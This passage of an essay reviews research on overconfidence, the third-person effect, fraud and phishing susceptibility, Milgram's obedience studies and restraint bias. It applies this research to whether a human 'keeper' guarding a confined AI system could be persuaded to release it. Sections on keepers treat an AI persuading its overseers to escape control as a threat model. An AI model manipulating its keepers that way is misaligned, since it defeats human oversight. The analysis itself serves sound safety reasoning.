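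They also object that few of the studies can show that the gap causes the behaviour. People who follow politics closely, for example, may both see a wider gap and be readier to correct other people's mistakes, without the gap causing the corrections. The behaviour may also depend on how much influence people see on others, rather than on the gap. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* cites a reanalysis of 14 earlier studies in which the influence people saw on others almost always predicted their support for censorship better than the influence they saw on themselves.

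Altay and Acerbi's surveys show a similar pattern for worry about misinformation. The more people thought themselves better than others at spotting misinformation, the more dangerous they thought it was (correlations of 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States). Most of that link came from low opinions of people in general. In a second pair of surveys, participants who were more worried also said they were more willing to share alarming headlines about misinformation, though what people say they would share doesn't always match what they do share.

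### Whether people underrate their own change

To find out whether people underestimate a message's effect on themselves or overestimate its effect on others, researchers have to compare how much the message changes attitudes with how much people think it does. The first attempts had contradictory results.

Juries in libel cases must judge how a defamatory story affected other people's opinion of its target, so jurors who overrate that effect might award too much. To study this problem, *Perceived impact of defamation* (Cohen, Mutz and colleagues, 1988) tested students with defamatory messages. The students' estimates of the effect on other people were closer to the real change than their estimates of the effect on themselves, which suggests that they underrated their own susceptibility. Albert Gunther, who had worked on that experiment, reported the opposite in 1991. He compared the opinions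 of people who had read a negative newspaper article about an American police chief with those of a control group who had not. People estimated the effect on themselves more accurately and overrated the effect on others. Gunther and Esther Thorson found the same with commercials in 1992.

Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, found a flaw in all three experiments. The researchers measured opinions on one scale and self-reported change on another, so a participant who marked "+2" for change had not necessarily moved two points on the opinion scale.

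Suppose an article moves everyone's opinion by one point, and people believe it moved others twice as much as themselves. If they use the change scale generously, they mark 1 for themselves and 2 for others, and seem to overestimate only the effect on others. If they use it sparingly, they mark 0.5 and 1, and with the same beliefs seem to underestimate only the effect on themselves.

Douglas and Sutton avoided the problem by using the same questions throughout. In their first experiment, 65 psychology students in New Zealand rated six statements about gun control from 1 to 7 and guessed how their classmates would rate them. A week later they read an article against gun control and rated the statements four more times, giving their own current views, their own views before reading, and their guesses at their classmates' views at both times. The change that students perceived in themselves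 is the difference between their current rating and the one they recalled, and the real change is the difference between their current rating and the one from the week before.

In two further experiments, Douglas and Sutton measured the real change by comparing people who had read a message with a control group who had not. The first involved 87 students and an article claiming that fossil fuels do no harm. The second involved 92 friends and relatives of students and an article claiming that fossil fuels are harmful. In *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories* (2008), they repeated the second design with 96 British students and a sheet of arguments that Princess Diana's death was no accident. Changes below are in points on the seven-point scale.

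| Message | Real change | Change people saw in themselves | Change they saw in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Fossil fuels are harmless | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Fossil fuels are harmful | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Diana's death was no accident | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

In every experiment, people noticed only part of their own change, between about a sixth and about three fifths of it. Their estimates of how much others changed did not differ reliably from the real change.

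The error seems to come from memory. The students in the gun control experiment had averaged 2.67 the week before. After reading the article they averaged 3.11, but the earlier ratings they remembered averaged 3.04, so they were unaware of most of the change. Anyone who remembers their old opinion as close to their new one will conclude that the article did nothing. This failure is more specific than the introspection illusion, because the students were wrong about what they used to think as well as about what had influenced them.

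Douglas and Sutton acknowledge a weakness in the first experiment. Participants could have taken "before reading the material" to mean a minute earlier, and answering questions about guns the week before may already have changed some minds. The later experiments avoid this problem by using control groups. In the Diana experiment, readers recalled having been much more sympathetic to the theories than the control group was, although students had been randomly assigned to the groups. The average reader moved nearly a point towards the theories but still disagreed with them, a change that is easy to overlook.

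The claim that people are right about others needs more caution. With samples this small, an estimate can be some way off without the difference being statistically reliable. For Diana, the students guessed a change of 0.71 when the real change was 0.93. They were also right only about how far their classmates had moved. They thought their classmates had started at 3.75 on gun control, when the class had averaged 2.67. In the first experiment, their estimate of their classmates' position barely rose from one week to the next (3.75 to 3.79). The 0.33 of change they saw in others came mostly from remembering those classmates as less keen on guns than the students had first estimated.

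There is also some doubt about how these results relate to the rest of the literature. Douglas and Sutton included the usual question of how much the message would influence participants themselves and others. In the second experiment, people who saw a wider gap between themselves and others on that question tended to see a wider gap in attitude change (a correlation of 0.40), but in the first and third the two measures were unrelated (−0.06 and 0.05). People's general impression of being hard to influence may therefore have little to do with how they would compare their opinions before and after a message.

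### Whether people overrate others' gullibility

Like Gunther's results, a 1989 study by Richard Perloff suggests that people overrate the effect on others. Perloff showed television news footage of the war in Lebanon to students who favoured neither side. Pro-Arab and pro-Israeli viewers expected the coverage to sway neutral people, but the neutral students' attitudes to Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization did not change. Partisans may be unusually bad judges, since they have the most to fear from the other side's message.

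People can also make both errors at once. In *Another Point of View*, Patrick Meirick describes an experiment that Chung and colleagues published in 2018, which combined the usual questions with a survey that measured participants' views twice. Participants saw opinion poll results. Those who moved towards the majority thought others had moved further that way than they themselves had, when in fact others had moved less. Those who moved away from the majority made the same mistake in the other direction. Both groups seem to have assumed their own reaction was typical, but overestimated it in others and underestimated it in themselves.

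Altay and Acerbi found that 77% of their participants thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they themselves were, while 18% thought the reverse. As with Svenson's drivers, if "people in general" means the median person, at most half can be less vulnerable, so at least 27% of participants were wrong. Altay and Acerbi did not test anyone's ability, and they point out that some of the 77% were right.

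They give three reasons to think better of the public. In surveys, people are on average good at telling false news from true, and if anything are more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. People mostly distrust and avoid unreliable sources. And from an early age, they can reject what incompetent or ill-intentioned people tell them. These findings count against the idea that most people will believe anything, but they don't show how often people succumb to a skilled manipulator.

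Other researchers did test ability. The University of Utah describes work by Lyons in which people judged the accuracy of Facebook headlines and then rated their own skill at it. About 90% said they were above average. Three in four overestimated themselves, and about a fifth did so by 50 percentiles or more. On average, respondents placed themselves 22 percentiles too high. This is overplacement in Moore and Healy's sense. Because one in four did not overestimate their ability, Lyons (2022), in *Why we should rethink the third-person effect*, objects to treating the whole gap as bias. He argues, from three national surveys with 10,004 respondents, that the usual measure mixes bias with justified confidence.

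Experiments that measure actual persuasion suggest that people differ less in their susceptibility than they suppose. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, ran 20 survey experiments on political messages. People's views shifted slightly in the direction of the information they received, and the shifts were similar across different kinds of people. If that is typical, someone who says "it works on them but not on me" is usually wrong about the difference. They may underrate the effect on themselves, overrate it on others, or both.

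### Keepers and their critics

Both errors are relevant to the dispute about guarding an AI system. A keeper has to judge in advance how far their attitudes would move, and Douglas and Sutton's participants misjudged how far theirs had moved even just after the change. A keeper who drifted as they did would give way a little and believe they had held the new view all along. If a colleague asked halfway through whether the system was having any effect, the keeper could honestly say no. Douglas and Sutton also warn that people who think a message cannot influence them may expose themselves to it carelessly, so a keeper might see no harm in a long conversation.

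Someone who argues that no keeper could hold out may be making the opposite error and underestimating other people's resistance. Most of the conditions that widen the gap between perceived influence on others and on oneself apply to the keeper such a critic imagines, a stranger who seems vulnerable and is exposed to the message for hours. The rule McLeod and colleagues describe, that more exposure means more influence, easily leads to the conclusion that anyone will crack if the AI talks for long enough. Critics who would exempt themselves have further reason to doubt that conclusion.

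None of these experiments involved a persuader that could answer back, let alone one with superhuman skill. Coppock's messages and Douglas and Sutton's articles were short and not adapted to the reader. The small changes they produced do not rule out larger ones from a long conversation, so the experiments cannot show that the critic is wrong. They do show that imagining other people giving in is poor evidence that they would.

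Keepers may be able to correct part of their error by estimating how much persuasion would move a typical colleague and assuming the same of themselves. In the second 2004 experiment, students using this method would have estimated a change of 0.54 points instead of 0.18, and the actual change was 0.51. But the estimate for the colleague would still come from experience with ordinary persuaders, so it would probably be too low for a much more skilled persuader.

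## Feeling immune to advertising, gifts and fraud

People who think messages sway others more than themselves may also have an illusion of invulnerability, expecting con artists to fool others but not them. This illusion is part of a broader tendency that the psychologist Neil Weinstein described in 1980 and called unrealistic optimism. People tend to think that misfortunes such as illness or divorce are less likely to happen to them than to others like them, and that good fortune is more likely.

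The illusion of invulnerability concerns a risk of harm, whereas the bias blind spot concerns the quality of a judgement. When Maya, the interviewer, concluded that her old university hadn't swayed her, she was defending her judgement. If she also thinks no applicant with a forged degree could fool her, she is claiming to be safe from harm. A person can hold either belief without the other. For example, an investor might admit that his hunches about shares are as biased as anyone's, yet feel sure that no swindler will get his savings because he never discusses money with strangers.

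When a harm is rare, most people who say it won't happen to them turn out to be right, even if they would be easy to fool. Gamble, Boyle and colleagues (2014), in *The causes and consequences of financial fraud among older Americans*, studied 787 people, of whom 93 reported a recent fraud. If all 787 had said beforehand that nobody would defraud them, 694 would have been right. And if a minority run most of the risk, the majority can truthfully say that their own risk is below the mean, just as nine of Benoît and Dubra's ten test-takers beat the mean score. To test a claim of immunity, researchers have to compare it with what people do when someone tries to influence or deceive them.

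### Doctors and drug companies

Drug companies have given doctors pens, lunches and holidays, and many doctors say these gifts don't affect them. *Of principles and pens* (2001) reports a confidential survey of 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) at one university. Among the residents, 61% said that promotions and contact with the industry did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other physicians were equally unaffected. So at least 45% said they were unaffected but did not believe the same of other physicians.

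Without prescribing records, the survey can't show which of them were wrong, but it does show that their principles were a poor guide to their conduct. The 13 residents who thought it inappropriate to accept conference lunches and the 18 who thought the same about pens had all accepted the gift they disapproved of.

The residents judged gifts mostly by price. The typical resident approved of all the inexpensive gifts and 60% of the expensive ones. Whether a gift was educational made little difference (80% against 75%). Judging by price makes sense if gifts work like bribes. But if they work by creating goodwill or giving salespeople access to doctors, a sandwich may be as effective as an expensive gift, and doctors who turn down only expensive gifts may still be influenced by the inexpensive ones.

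A researcher who ran a later survey told I.M. Matters (2010), a magazine for internists, that about 36% of physicians thought gifts or food affected their own prescribing, while 52% thought they affected their colleagues'. The researcher said a 2001 survey had found almost the same thing. If that was the survey of residents, the results were only partly similar, because residents were about as likely to say they were influenced but much more likely to think other doctors were. The researcher also thought doctors were underrating the influence on themselves rather than overrating the influence on others. That may be right, but doctors' opinions alone can't show whether it is.

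*The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (1992) compares doctors' beliefs about their own prescribing with records of drug use. Drug companies had invited the doctors on all-expenses-paid trips to company-sponsored symposia at holiday resorts. The researchers asked ten of the doctors invited to each symposium how likely such an enticement was to affect their prescribing, and most of those who went believed that it would not. The hospital pharmacy's records covered 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after. Average use of one of the two drugs studied rose from 81 units to 272, and use of the other rose from 34 to 87. Use at large hospitals and major medical centres nationwide did not follow the same pattern.

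Most of these doctors were probably wrong about the trips' influence on them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the pharmacy's records show how much of each drug the hospital used but not who prescribed it. A few enthusiastic doctors could have caused the whole increase while those who denied any influence prescribed as before.

The trips may not have caused the increase. The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* objects that researchers who study drug marketing don't choose the doctors at random. Doctors who go to hear about a drug may already be thinking of prescribing it. Comparing the hospital with others across the country makes a general trend an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't address this objection. To do that, someone would have to invite doctors at random.

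A Cornell press release on Medical Xpress (2020) describes a larger study, by Colleen Carey and colleagues, of drug firms' payments and doctors' prescribing under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Doctors' dealings with sales representatives increased the firms' revenue. For many of the drugs, a firm would break even if the doctor prescribed the drug once more over the next year. A doctor who writes thousands of prescriptions could hardly notice one more, and so can honestly deny being influenced by a visit that paid for itself. The researchers did not find that the visits improved prescribing, or any clear evidence that the payments harmed patients.

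This research shows that doctors commonly deny being influenced, and that drug firms can profit from changes too small for a doctor to notice. None of it tested whether the doctors who were most confident they were immune were easier or harder to influence than the rest.

### Advertising and stories

People who feel immune to advertising may be thinking only of messages that look like advertising. Dal Cin, Zanna and Fong argue in *Narrative Persuasion and Overcoming Resistance* (2004) that stories get past people's defences partly because people don't expect a story to influence them. A story also makes its point through events, which gives the audience no specific argument to reject. They mention that the US Office of National Drug Control Policy negotiated with television networks to put anti-drug storylines into popular series. A viewer who dismissed every advert could still absorb the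 programme's message.

Thinking well of oneself can also make a person easier to persuade. *Decreasing Resistance by Affirming the Self* (Jacks and O'Brien, 2004) describes studies in which people were more open to a persuasive message just after their self-image had been boosted. This happened when the boost was unrelated to the message or consistent with it, as when someone tells a neighbour how supportive he is and then asks him for a lift to the bank. When the boost clashed with the message, people resisted more. For example, praising someone's caution and then asking them to do something reckless tends to backfire.

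People who think of themselves as careful may well resist a plainly reckless request. A skilled swindler would therefore present the request as the careful thing to do, or appeal to some other quality the victim is proud of. Similarly, a keeper who is proud of being hard to fool may be less on guard against an appeal to fairness or kindness than against tricks.

These arguments explain how someone could feel safe and still be open to influence, but they don't show that feeling safe does harm. *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) comes closer, because in its experiments people resisted deceptive adverts best after a procedure that made them see they were vulnerable.

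### Victims of fraud

*Caught in the Scammer's Net* (Shadel, Pak and Sauer, 2014), a survey of over 11,000 American adults, found that 79% of internet users were concerned about online scams, although many did not take basic precautions. People may worry about scams in general and still trust a particular caller, just as the students Ehrlinger and colleagues studied admitted to bias more readily in general than in a specific case.

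Gamble and colleagues looked for a link between overconfidence and fraud in a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area. Participants were 82 years old on average, and about three quarters were women. They answered nine questions about finance, such as how bond prices respond to interest rates, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 (not at all) to 3 (extremely). Their overconfidence score was the sum of their ratings on the questions they got wrong, so someone who gave three wrong answers and was fairly confident of each (a rating of 2) scored 6.

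The 93 victims averaged 4.89 on this scale and the other participants 4.08. After adjusting for age, Gamble and colleagues estimated that each extra point multiplied the odds of fraud by e^0.065, or about 1.07. A rise of one standard deviation, 3.6 points, therefore multiplied them by

e^(3.6 × 0.065) ≈ 1.26

For a person at average risk, that means a rise from about 12 chances in 100 to between 14 and 15. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error that runs from about a 3% to a 55% increase in the odds. When Gamble and colleagues adjusted for education instead of age, the link fell just short of statistical significance.

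Being confident in wrong answers was associated with more fraud, but neither confidence nor poor financial knowledge alone reliably predicted it. Victims' total confidence, across both right and wrong answers, was 19.53 out of a possible 27, compared with 18.73 for everyone else. Judging someone's risk therefore requires testing their knowledge as well as noting how confident they are.

Researchers often measure victims' confidence only after the fraud, which may have changed it. Gamble and colleagues partly avoided this problem by taking overconfidence scores from each participant's first survey of financial decision-making and counting frauds reported then or in later years. But 31 of the 93 victims reported a fraud in that first survey, so the researchers measured their confidence after the fraud. The other 62 reported one only in later years, which makes it unlikely that the fraud explains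 their overconfidence. The published estimate combines both groups.

Fraud seems to change people's attitudes to money. Gamble and colleagues offered participants an imaginary gamble with an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it by 10%. Among 59 victims with comparable answers from before and after the fraud, the share willing to take it rose from 12% to 29%. Among people who reported no fraud, it stayed at 20%. If fraud also makes people more confident in their opinions, the 31 early victims would make the link between overconfidence and fraud look too strong. If fraud lowers their confidence, which seems at least as likely, they would make the link look too weak.

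The researchers also relied on victims to report fraud. Older participants gave answers that suggested they were easier to scam, yet they reported fewer frauds than younger ones. Gamble and colleagues suggest that older participants may have been less likely to realise they had been cheated, or less willing to admit it. If overconfident people are also slow to realise it, the study will have counted some victims among them as non-victims, and the true link between overconfidence and fraud would be stronger than estimated.

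Even if people reported fraud perfectly, a study like this couldn't show that overconfidence causes it. People who manage their own investments may be more confident about finance and also meet more swindlers. On balance, being confidently wrong looks like a modest warning sign of fraud, and it may be a cause.

### Confidence in spotting phishing emails

Phishing emails imitate messages from a bank, a shop or an employer to get people to hand over passwords or money. Researchers can test people on these emails and mark their answers instead of relying on victims' reports. Wang, Li and Rao (2016), in *Overconfidence in Phishing Email Detection*, showed each of 600 American adults pictures of sixteen emails, drawn at random from a pool of fifty phishing and genuine emails. On average, participants judged 67% of their emails correctly. Participants also reported their confidence at three stages.

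| When they answered | What they judged | Average answer | Variation in accuracy it explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any emails | Whether they could recognise phishing emails | – | 2.5% |
| After each email | How sure they were of that judgement | 81% | 7.1% |
| After all sixteen | What share they had got right | 68% | 1.9% |

Four people in five were surer of their individual judgements than their accuracy justified. Their estimates of their overall score were right on average, but a typical person's estimate was out by about 24 percentage points, or nearly four emails. Wang and colleagues suggest, following earlier research, that people estimate their total from how hard the whole set seemed, rather than by averaging their confidence in each answer. This seems to correct the group's overconfidence on average, but it does little to help individuals know how well they did.

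More confident people were slightly more accurate at every stage. The answers they gave beforehand are the closest to a keeper's assurance. If those answers and the accuracy scores follow bell curves, about 55% of the more confident half would also be in the more accurate half, compared with 45% of the less confident half. Being in the more confident half would then have a likelihood ratio of 55 ÷ 45, or about 1.2, as evidence of being in the more accurate half. The ratio for people's confidence in their individual judgements is about 1.4.

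People who were familiar with the company an email appeared to come from, or who were generally optimistic, were more confident but not reliably more accurate. Victims of identity theft were not reliably more accurate or less confident than others. People who spent longer on the emails were more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But Wang and colleagues did not assign anyone to be optimistic or to take their time, so these results don't show what causes overconfidence. Participants also knew they were looking for fakes, which probably made them more alert than someone clearing an inbox.

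Despite his expertise, Rao, one of the three authors, nearly fell for a phishing email in 2016, according to Technology Decisions' *Phishers rely on overconfidence, study shows*. He had just sent a package with the delivery company UPS, and the email claimed to come from UPS and said there was a problem with his package. In another week he would probably have found the same email suspicious, so his record of spotting fakes would have been a poor guide to whether he would spot this one that day.

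Wang and colleagues mention two earlier studies with conflicting results. In an experiment with 53 undergraduates, about 92% misclassified phishing emails, although 89% had said they were confident they could spot them. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it may seem, because a person can misjudge an email or two and still be fairly good at the task. The other study, of people in small businesses, found no evidence of overconfidence about computer threats. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* found a weak positive link between confidence and accuracy for both genuine and phishing emails.

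Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, think that researchers have reached opposite conclusions partly because they have not separated confidence in a particular judgement from confidence in one's abilities in general. They asked 503 people to judge the accuracy of news headlines. People who were confident in a particular judgement were more likely to be right, but people who were more confident in their abilities in general were less accurate. When they repeated the study with 498 other people, the first result held up and the second was less consistent.

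Wang and colleagues' figures fit the same distinction. People's confidence in their judgment of each email was nearly three times as informative about accuracy as their advance opinion of their own skill. A keeper who says "I could never be talked round" is expressing general confidence, before there is any particular argument to judge. If the keeper later says that a specific argument is a trick, that opinion probably deserves more trust than the original assurance.

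### Scams and fakes made with AI

Many people learned to spot scams by their clumsy writing, but AI has made that sign less reliable. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on phishing emails written by language models, notes that these emails have fewer obvious spelling and grammar mistakes and tend to combine more kinds of persuasion than emails written by people. Readers recognise emails that appeal to scarcity more easily, but adding an appeal to authority makes phishing emails significantly harder to detect. The review lists overconfidence among the traits that may make people pay less attention to warning signs.

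People's confidence in their judgments can still reflect their accuracy when AI writes the emails. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 to write pairs of emails for an invented company, one phishing and one harmless, on the same subject and in a similar tone. Some of the harmless emails contained links, deadlines and other suspicious features so that no simple rule would separate the two kinds. Participants, who had first completed a short training module, were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

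People do worse with faces and moving images. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) reports Australian research in which most people believed they could spot AI-generated faces but often looked for flaws that newer images no longer have. The images fooled even people who were exceptionally good at recognising faces. The researchers warn that this confidence could make people more vulnerable to fraud, which is plausible, though judging pictures in a test differs from sending money to a stranger. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged deepfake videos, in which AI has altered or swapped someone's face, and were overconfident about the fake ones.

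Other researchers have found people more cautious. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, people judging AI-generated pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors were right 63.7% of the time, and their average confidence was lower than their accuracy for every image generator except FLUX.1-dev. Confidence that is modest for most generators may be too high for another, and viewers have no way of knowing which one made a picture. In *Is this real?*, people did badly on deepfake images and tended to take them for real, but they also reported low confidence. They did better than a detection program on deepfake videos.

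*Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (2026) found in a survey that migrants who were more confident that they could recognise AI-generated content scored lower on an index of vulnerability to deception. The researchers take this as a sign that the ability to recognise such content protects people. But the survey measured confidence, and Wang and colleagues found that confidence in one's skill is a poor guide to the skill itself. People who generally think well of themselves might also report both high confidence and low vulnerability.

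The widest gap between confidence and performance comes from a test of voices in phone scams. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged whether recordings were of people or of AI. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, yet 47% of them were very confident in at least five of their decisions. The AI voices were designed to imitate the features that listeners took as signs of a human speaker, so those features were no longer a reliable basis for confidence. The sample seems to have been small, since the percentages reported for another question fit a group of 22 people or a small multiple of that. The 37.5% figure may therefore depend heavily on the particular listeners and recordings.

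During the task, confidence fell for 54.5% of the listeners and rose for 22.7%. Similarly, Moore and Healy's students were far too certain before a quiz and much less so after it.

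## Predicting and remembering one's own conduct under pressure

People who say they would resist pressure are predicting their own conduct, usually in a situation they have never been in. Psychologists have often compared such predictions with what people went on to do. The best-known comparison comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s.

### Milgram's forecasters

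An experimenter told each volunteer to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. According to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*, 65% of the volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts, but Yale psychology students had predicted that only 1.2% would.

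Those students were predicting other people's behavior. Milgram also described the experiment to 110 psychiatrists, students and middle-class adults and asked what they themselves would do. All of them expected to stop before the end. Some no doubt would have, but because everyone gave the same answer, it had a likelihood ratio of one and could not help identify them.

The pressure on the volunteers was fairly crude. When someone hesitated, the experimenter used a few fixed phrases, such as "The experiment requires that you continue," and offered no arguments suited to that person. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* notes that Milgram's own recordings and notes show that the volunteers were far from emotionally detached, so indifference does not explain their obedience. People who imagine themselves in the experiment are therefore probably right that they would hate it, but wrong to assume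 that hating it would make them stop.

The 65% figure comes from one of many versions of the experiment, which Milgram usually ran with 40 people and sometimes with 20. When he moved it from Yale to Bridgeport, 47.5% of participants continued to the maximum shock, compared with 62.5% in the matching version at Yale. Samples of 20 or 40 leave each rate uncertain, but even the Bridgeport rate is about forty times what the students predicted.

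The New England Skeptical Society (2008) describes a partial replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger. He stopped everyone at 150 volts because 79% of Milgram's participants who gave that shock had gone on to the 450-volt maximum. In Burger's study, 70% gave the 150-volt shock, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance. If the 79% still held, about 55% would have reached 450 volts (0.70 × 0.79), though Burger screened his volunteers more thoroughly than Milgram did. According to FORRT, volunteers who first watched someone else refuse obeyed as often as the others.

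Several other early researchers asked people to predict how much obedience they would find, and Meyer (2021), in *A failure to predict*, reports that the predictions were always inaccurate. Mazzocco and Reitler (2025), in *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, had 414 people read a gripping first-person account of the experiment, which ought to have made the pressure easier to imagine. They also told half of them that 65% of Milgram's participants had obeyed. Participants still generally predicted much less obedience than Milgram found, and less from themselves than from the average person.

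Milgram's experimenter had advantages that a confined AI system would lack. He represented a respected university, and the volunteers had no reason to suspect him of manipulating them, whereas the AI's keeper would be on guard from the start. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often keepers would give in, but much better evidence that people can badly misjudge how they would act under a kind of pressure they have never experienced.

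### Forecasts of one's own generosity

Milgram's forecasters were wrong about other people as well as themselves. When the conduct is more familiar, people seem to do better at predicting others.

People typically expect to act more generously than their peers, and Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, examined whether they are too cynical about others or too flattering about themselves. Before a charity sale of daffodils at Cornell, 83% of the students surveyed said they would buy a flower, and the students expected 56% of their peers to do so, but only 43% bought one. In another experiment, students predicted how much of a $5 payment they would give to charity. They expected to give $2.44 on average and thought others would give $1.83, but the actual average was $1.53, so they overestimated their peers slightly and themselves much more.

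The daffodil figures put a limit on how much a student's forecast was worth. Out of every 100 students, 83 said they would buy and 43 did. Even if all 43 buyers had said so beforehand, 40 of the 57 who didn't buy had said so too. The likelihood ratio of "I will buy a daffodil" as evidence of a purchase is then at most

1 ÷ (40/57) ≈ 1.4

Epley and Dunning's last two experiments suggest that people make this error partly because they use information about how others have behaved to predict other people's conduct but are unwilling to use it to predict their own. Someone who hears that most people don't buy a daffodil will lower their estimate of the chance that the next student will buy one, but won't change their estimate for themselves. This may also partly explain why Mazzocco and Reitler's participants expected to do better than average in Milgram's laboratory.

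An article in The Psychologist (2014) reports the same pattern for cooperating with a partner in an experiment and for voting, and concludes that people understand others' behavior better than their own. Most of the support comes from Dunning and his collaborators, so it is less independent than one might expect from the number of studies.

Experience may explain the difference from Milgram's results. Students have seen plenty of people walk past a charity stall, so they know roughly how often it happens, but nobody Milgram asked had seen people ordered to electrocute a stranger. If so, knowing how other people behave is a good corrective only for ordinary situations.

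### Calm forecasts and heated moments

People also make most forecasts about themselves while they are calm. The economist George Loewenstein argued in 1996 that people in one physical or emotional state have trouble predicting what they will want in another. A person who has just eaten underestimates how hunger will change their choices, and the same is true of pain, fear, anger and craving. Psychologists call this the empathy gap. Unlike self-flattery, this failure of imagination also leads people to underestimate a state's effect on others, as Milgram's forecasters did.

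In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen asked people, some hungry and some who had just eaten, to choose between fruit and junk food. They would receive the snack a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry. Among those due to receive it in the late afternoon, 78% of the hungry choosers picked junk food, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. Their hunger when choosing should have made no difference to what they would want a week later. When the snacks arrived, people could change their minds, and many who had chosen fruit took the junk food.

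In *The Restraint Bias*, Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009) went on to study how people act on such misjudgements. They use "restraint bias" to mean a tendency to overestimate one's control over impulses. Jarrett (2009), in *Step away from the cookie jar!*, and Live Science, in *Temptation Harder to Resist Than You Think, Study Suggests*, describe their four studies.

In the first study, 74 students did a memory task that took either two minutes or a tiring twenty. Those who did the short version rated themselves better at overcoming mental fatigue and planned to leave about 60% of their coursework until the end of term, compared with 53% among the tired students. In the second, 79 people entering or leaving a college cafeteria ranked seven snacks and took one away. They could eat it at any time, but if they brought it back after a week, they could keep it and collect four euros.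 People who had just eaten tended to take their first or second favourite, while hungry people tended to take their second or third. Those who had eaten were also less likely to bring the snack back.

Both studies compared people in different states. The third is the only one in which the researchers changed what people believed about their self-control. They gave 53 student smokers a sham test of impulse control and told some that they had a lot and others that they had little. The students then had to watch the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking. They could leave a cigarette in another room, put it on the desk, hold it, or keep it unlit in their mouth, and they stood to win more money for a more tempting choice. Students told they had a lot of impulse control typically held the cigarette, while the others typically left it on the desk. About 33% of the first group smoked during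 the film, compared with just over 11% of the second.

If the two groups were about equal in size, 9 smokers lapsed in one and 3 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten, so the lapse rates are weak evidence by themselves. The experiment also measured the effect of a false belief that the researchers had planted, so it doesn't show that the confidence people develop on their own is false.

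The fourth study is more helpful on that point. It followed 55 people from a programme for quitting smoking who had gone at least three weeks without a cigarette. Those who thought they had more control over their impulses made less effort to avoid temptations such as the company of smokers, and four months later they were more likely to have relapsed. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so some other difference between the participants could explain the relapses. For example, someone who had quit half-heartedly might claim to be in control and also keep sitting with smokers.

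Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of any of the four studies, and the samples were small and mostly students. Live Science reports Nordgren's conclusion that the people most confident of their self-control are the most likely to give in. The smoking experiment supports only the narrower claim that confident people chose a harder test and then failed it more often. Nobody measured how they would have done with the cigarette on the desk.

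Nordgren thinks the finding extends to moments of despair and rage, and a Kellogg School of Management press release connects the research to the question of how much oversight business and political leaders need. The studies involved snacks and cigarettes, which are very different from either. But a long conversation can leave someone tired, frightened or full of pity, and a keeper gives an assurance before feeling any of these.

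### Confidence in defending one's opinions

The study that Albarracín and Karan mention, in which confidence backfired, deals with arguments rather than appetites. In *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information*, Albarracín and Mitchell (2004) define "defensive confidence" as a person's standing belief that they can defend their opinions against attack. They measured it with twelve statements that people rate from 1 (not at all characteristic of me) to 5 (extremely characteristic of me). One is "I could stand by my ideas in front of anybody." Another says that one can always defend one's feelings and opinions, and begins "No matter what I read or hear", which is very close to the reply in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Two groups of students gave that statement average ratings of 3.60 and 3.76, so agreeing with it is common.

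The trait is fairly stable. Scores taken two weeks apart correlated at 0.83, and students who were confident about defending their views on abortion tended to be confident about the death penalty and the university's football team as well. The trait correlates only weakly with verbal intelligence (0.14), and most strongly with wanting to have an opinion on everything (about 0.46) and feeling at ease when speaking in public (0.47). A high score may therefore reflect comfort with holding and voicing opinions more than skill at arguing.

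Albarracín and Mitchell expected confident people to read more of what they disagree with, because they don't fear it, and to change their minds as a result. They tested the prediction about reading first. Forty students were told that a fictitious "Bureau of Sociology Education Research" wanted their help with textbooks, then rated how much they would like to read articles for and against abortion and euthanasia. In the next experiment, 75 students first wrote about either a time when they had felt sure that nothing could change their mind or a time when they had felt that anything could. In the last one, 193 students filled in the confidence scale at the start of the semester and later chose between articles on abortion.

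The table gives the correlation between students' existing opinions and their preference for an article that agreed with them. A high correlation means they mostly wanted to read their own side.

| Experiment | Topic | Less confident students | More confident students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students | Abortion | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 40 students | Euthanasia | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 75 students, confidence induced by writing | Abortion | 0.69 | 0.36 |
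| 193 students | Abortion | 0.54 | 0.30 |

More confident students were less drawn to their own side every time, though no keener on the opposing side. This held even when the researchers had raised or lowered the students' confidence, which is good evidence that confidence causes the difference. Albarracín and Mitchell compare this with research by Wilson and colleagues, who found that people are wary of subliminal messages but happy to face ordinary persuasive ones, even though the ordinary ones work better.

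The 193 students then read the article they had chosen. Both articles made a strong case. Afterwards the students gave their opinions again, on different scales so that they couldn't repeat their earlier answers. The more confident students' opinions were less stable, with a correlation of 0.37 between the opinions before and after, compared with 0.70 among the less confident.

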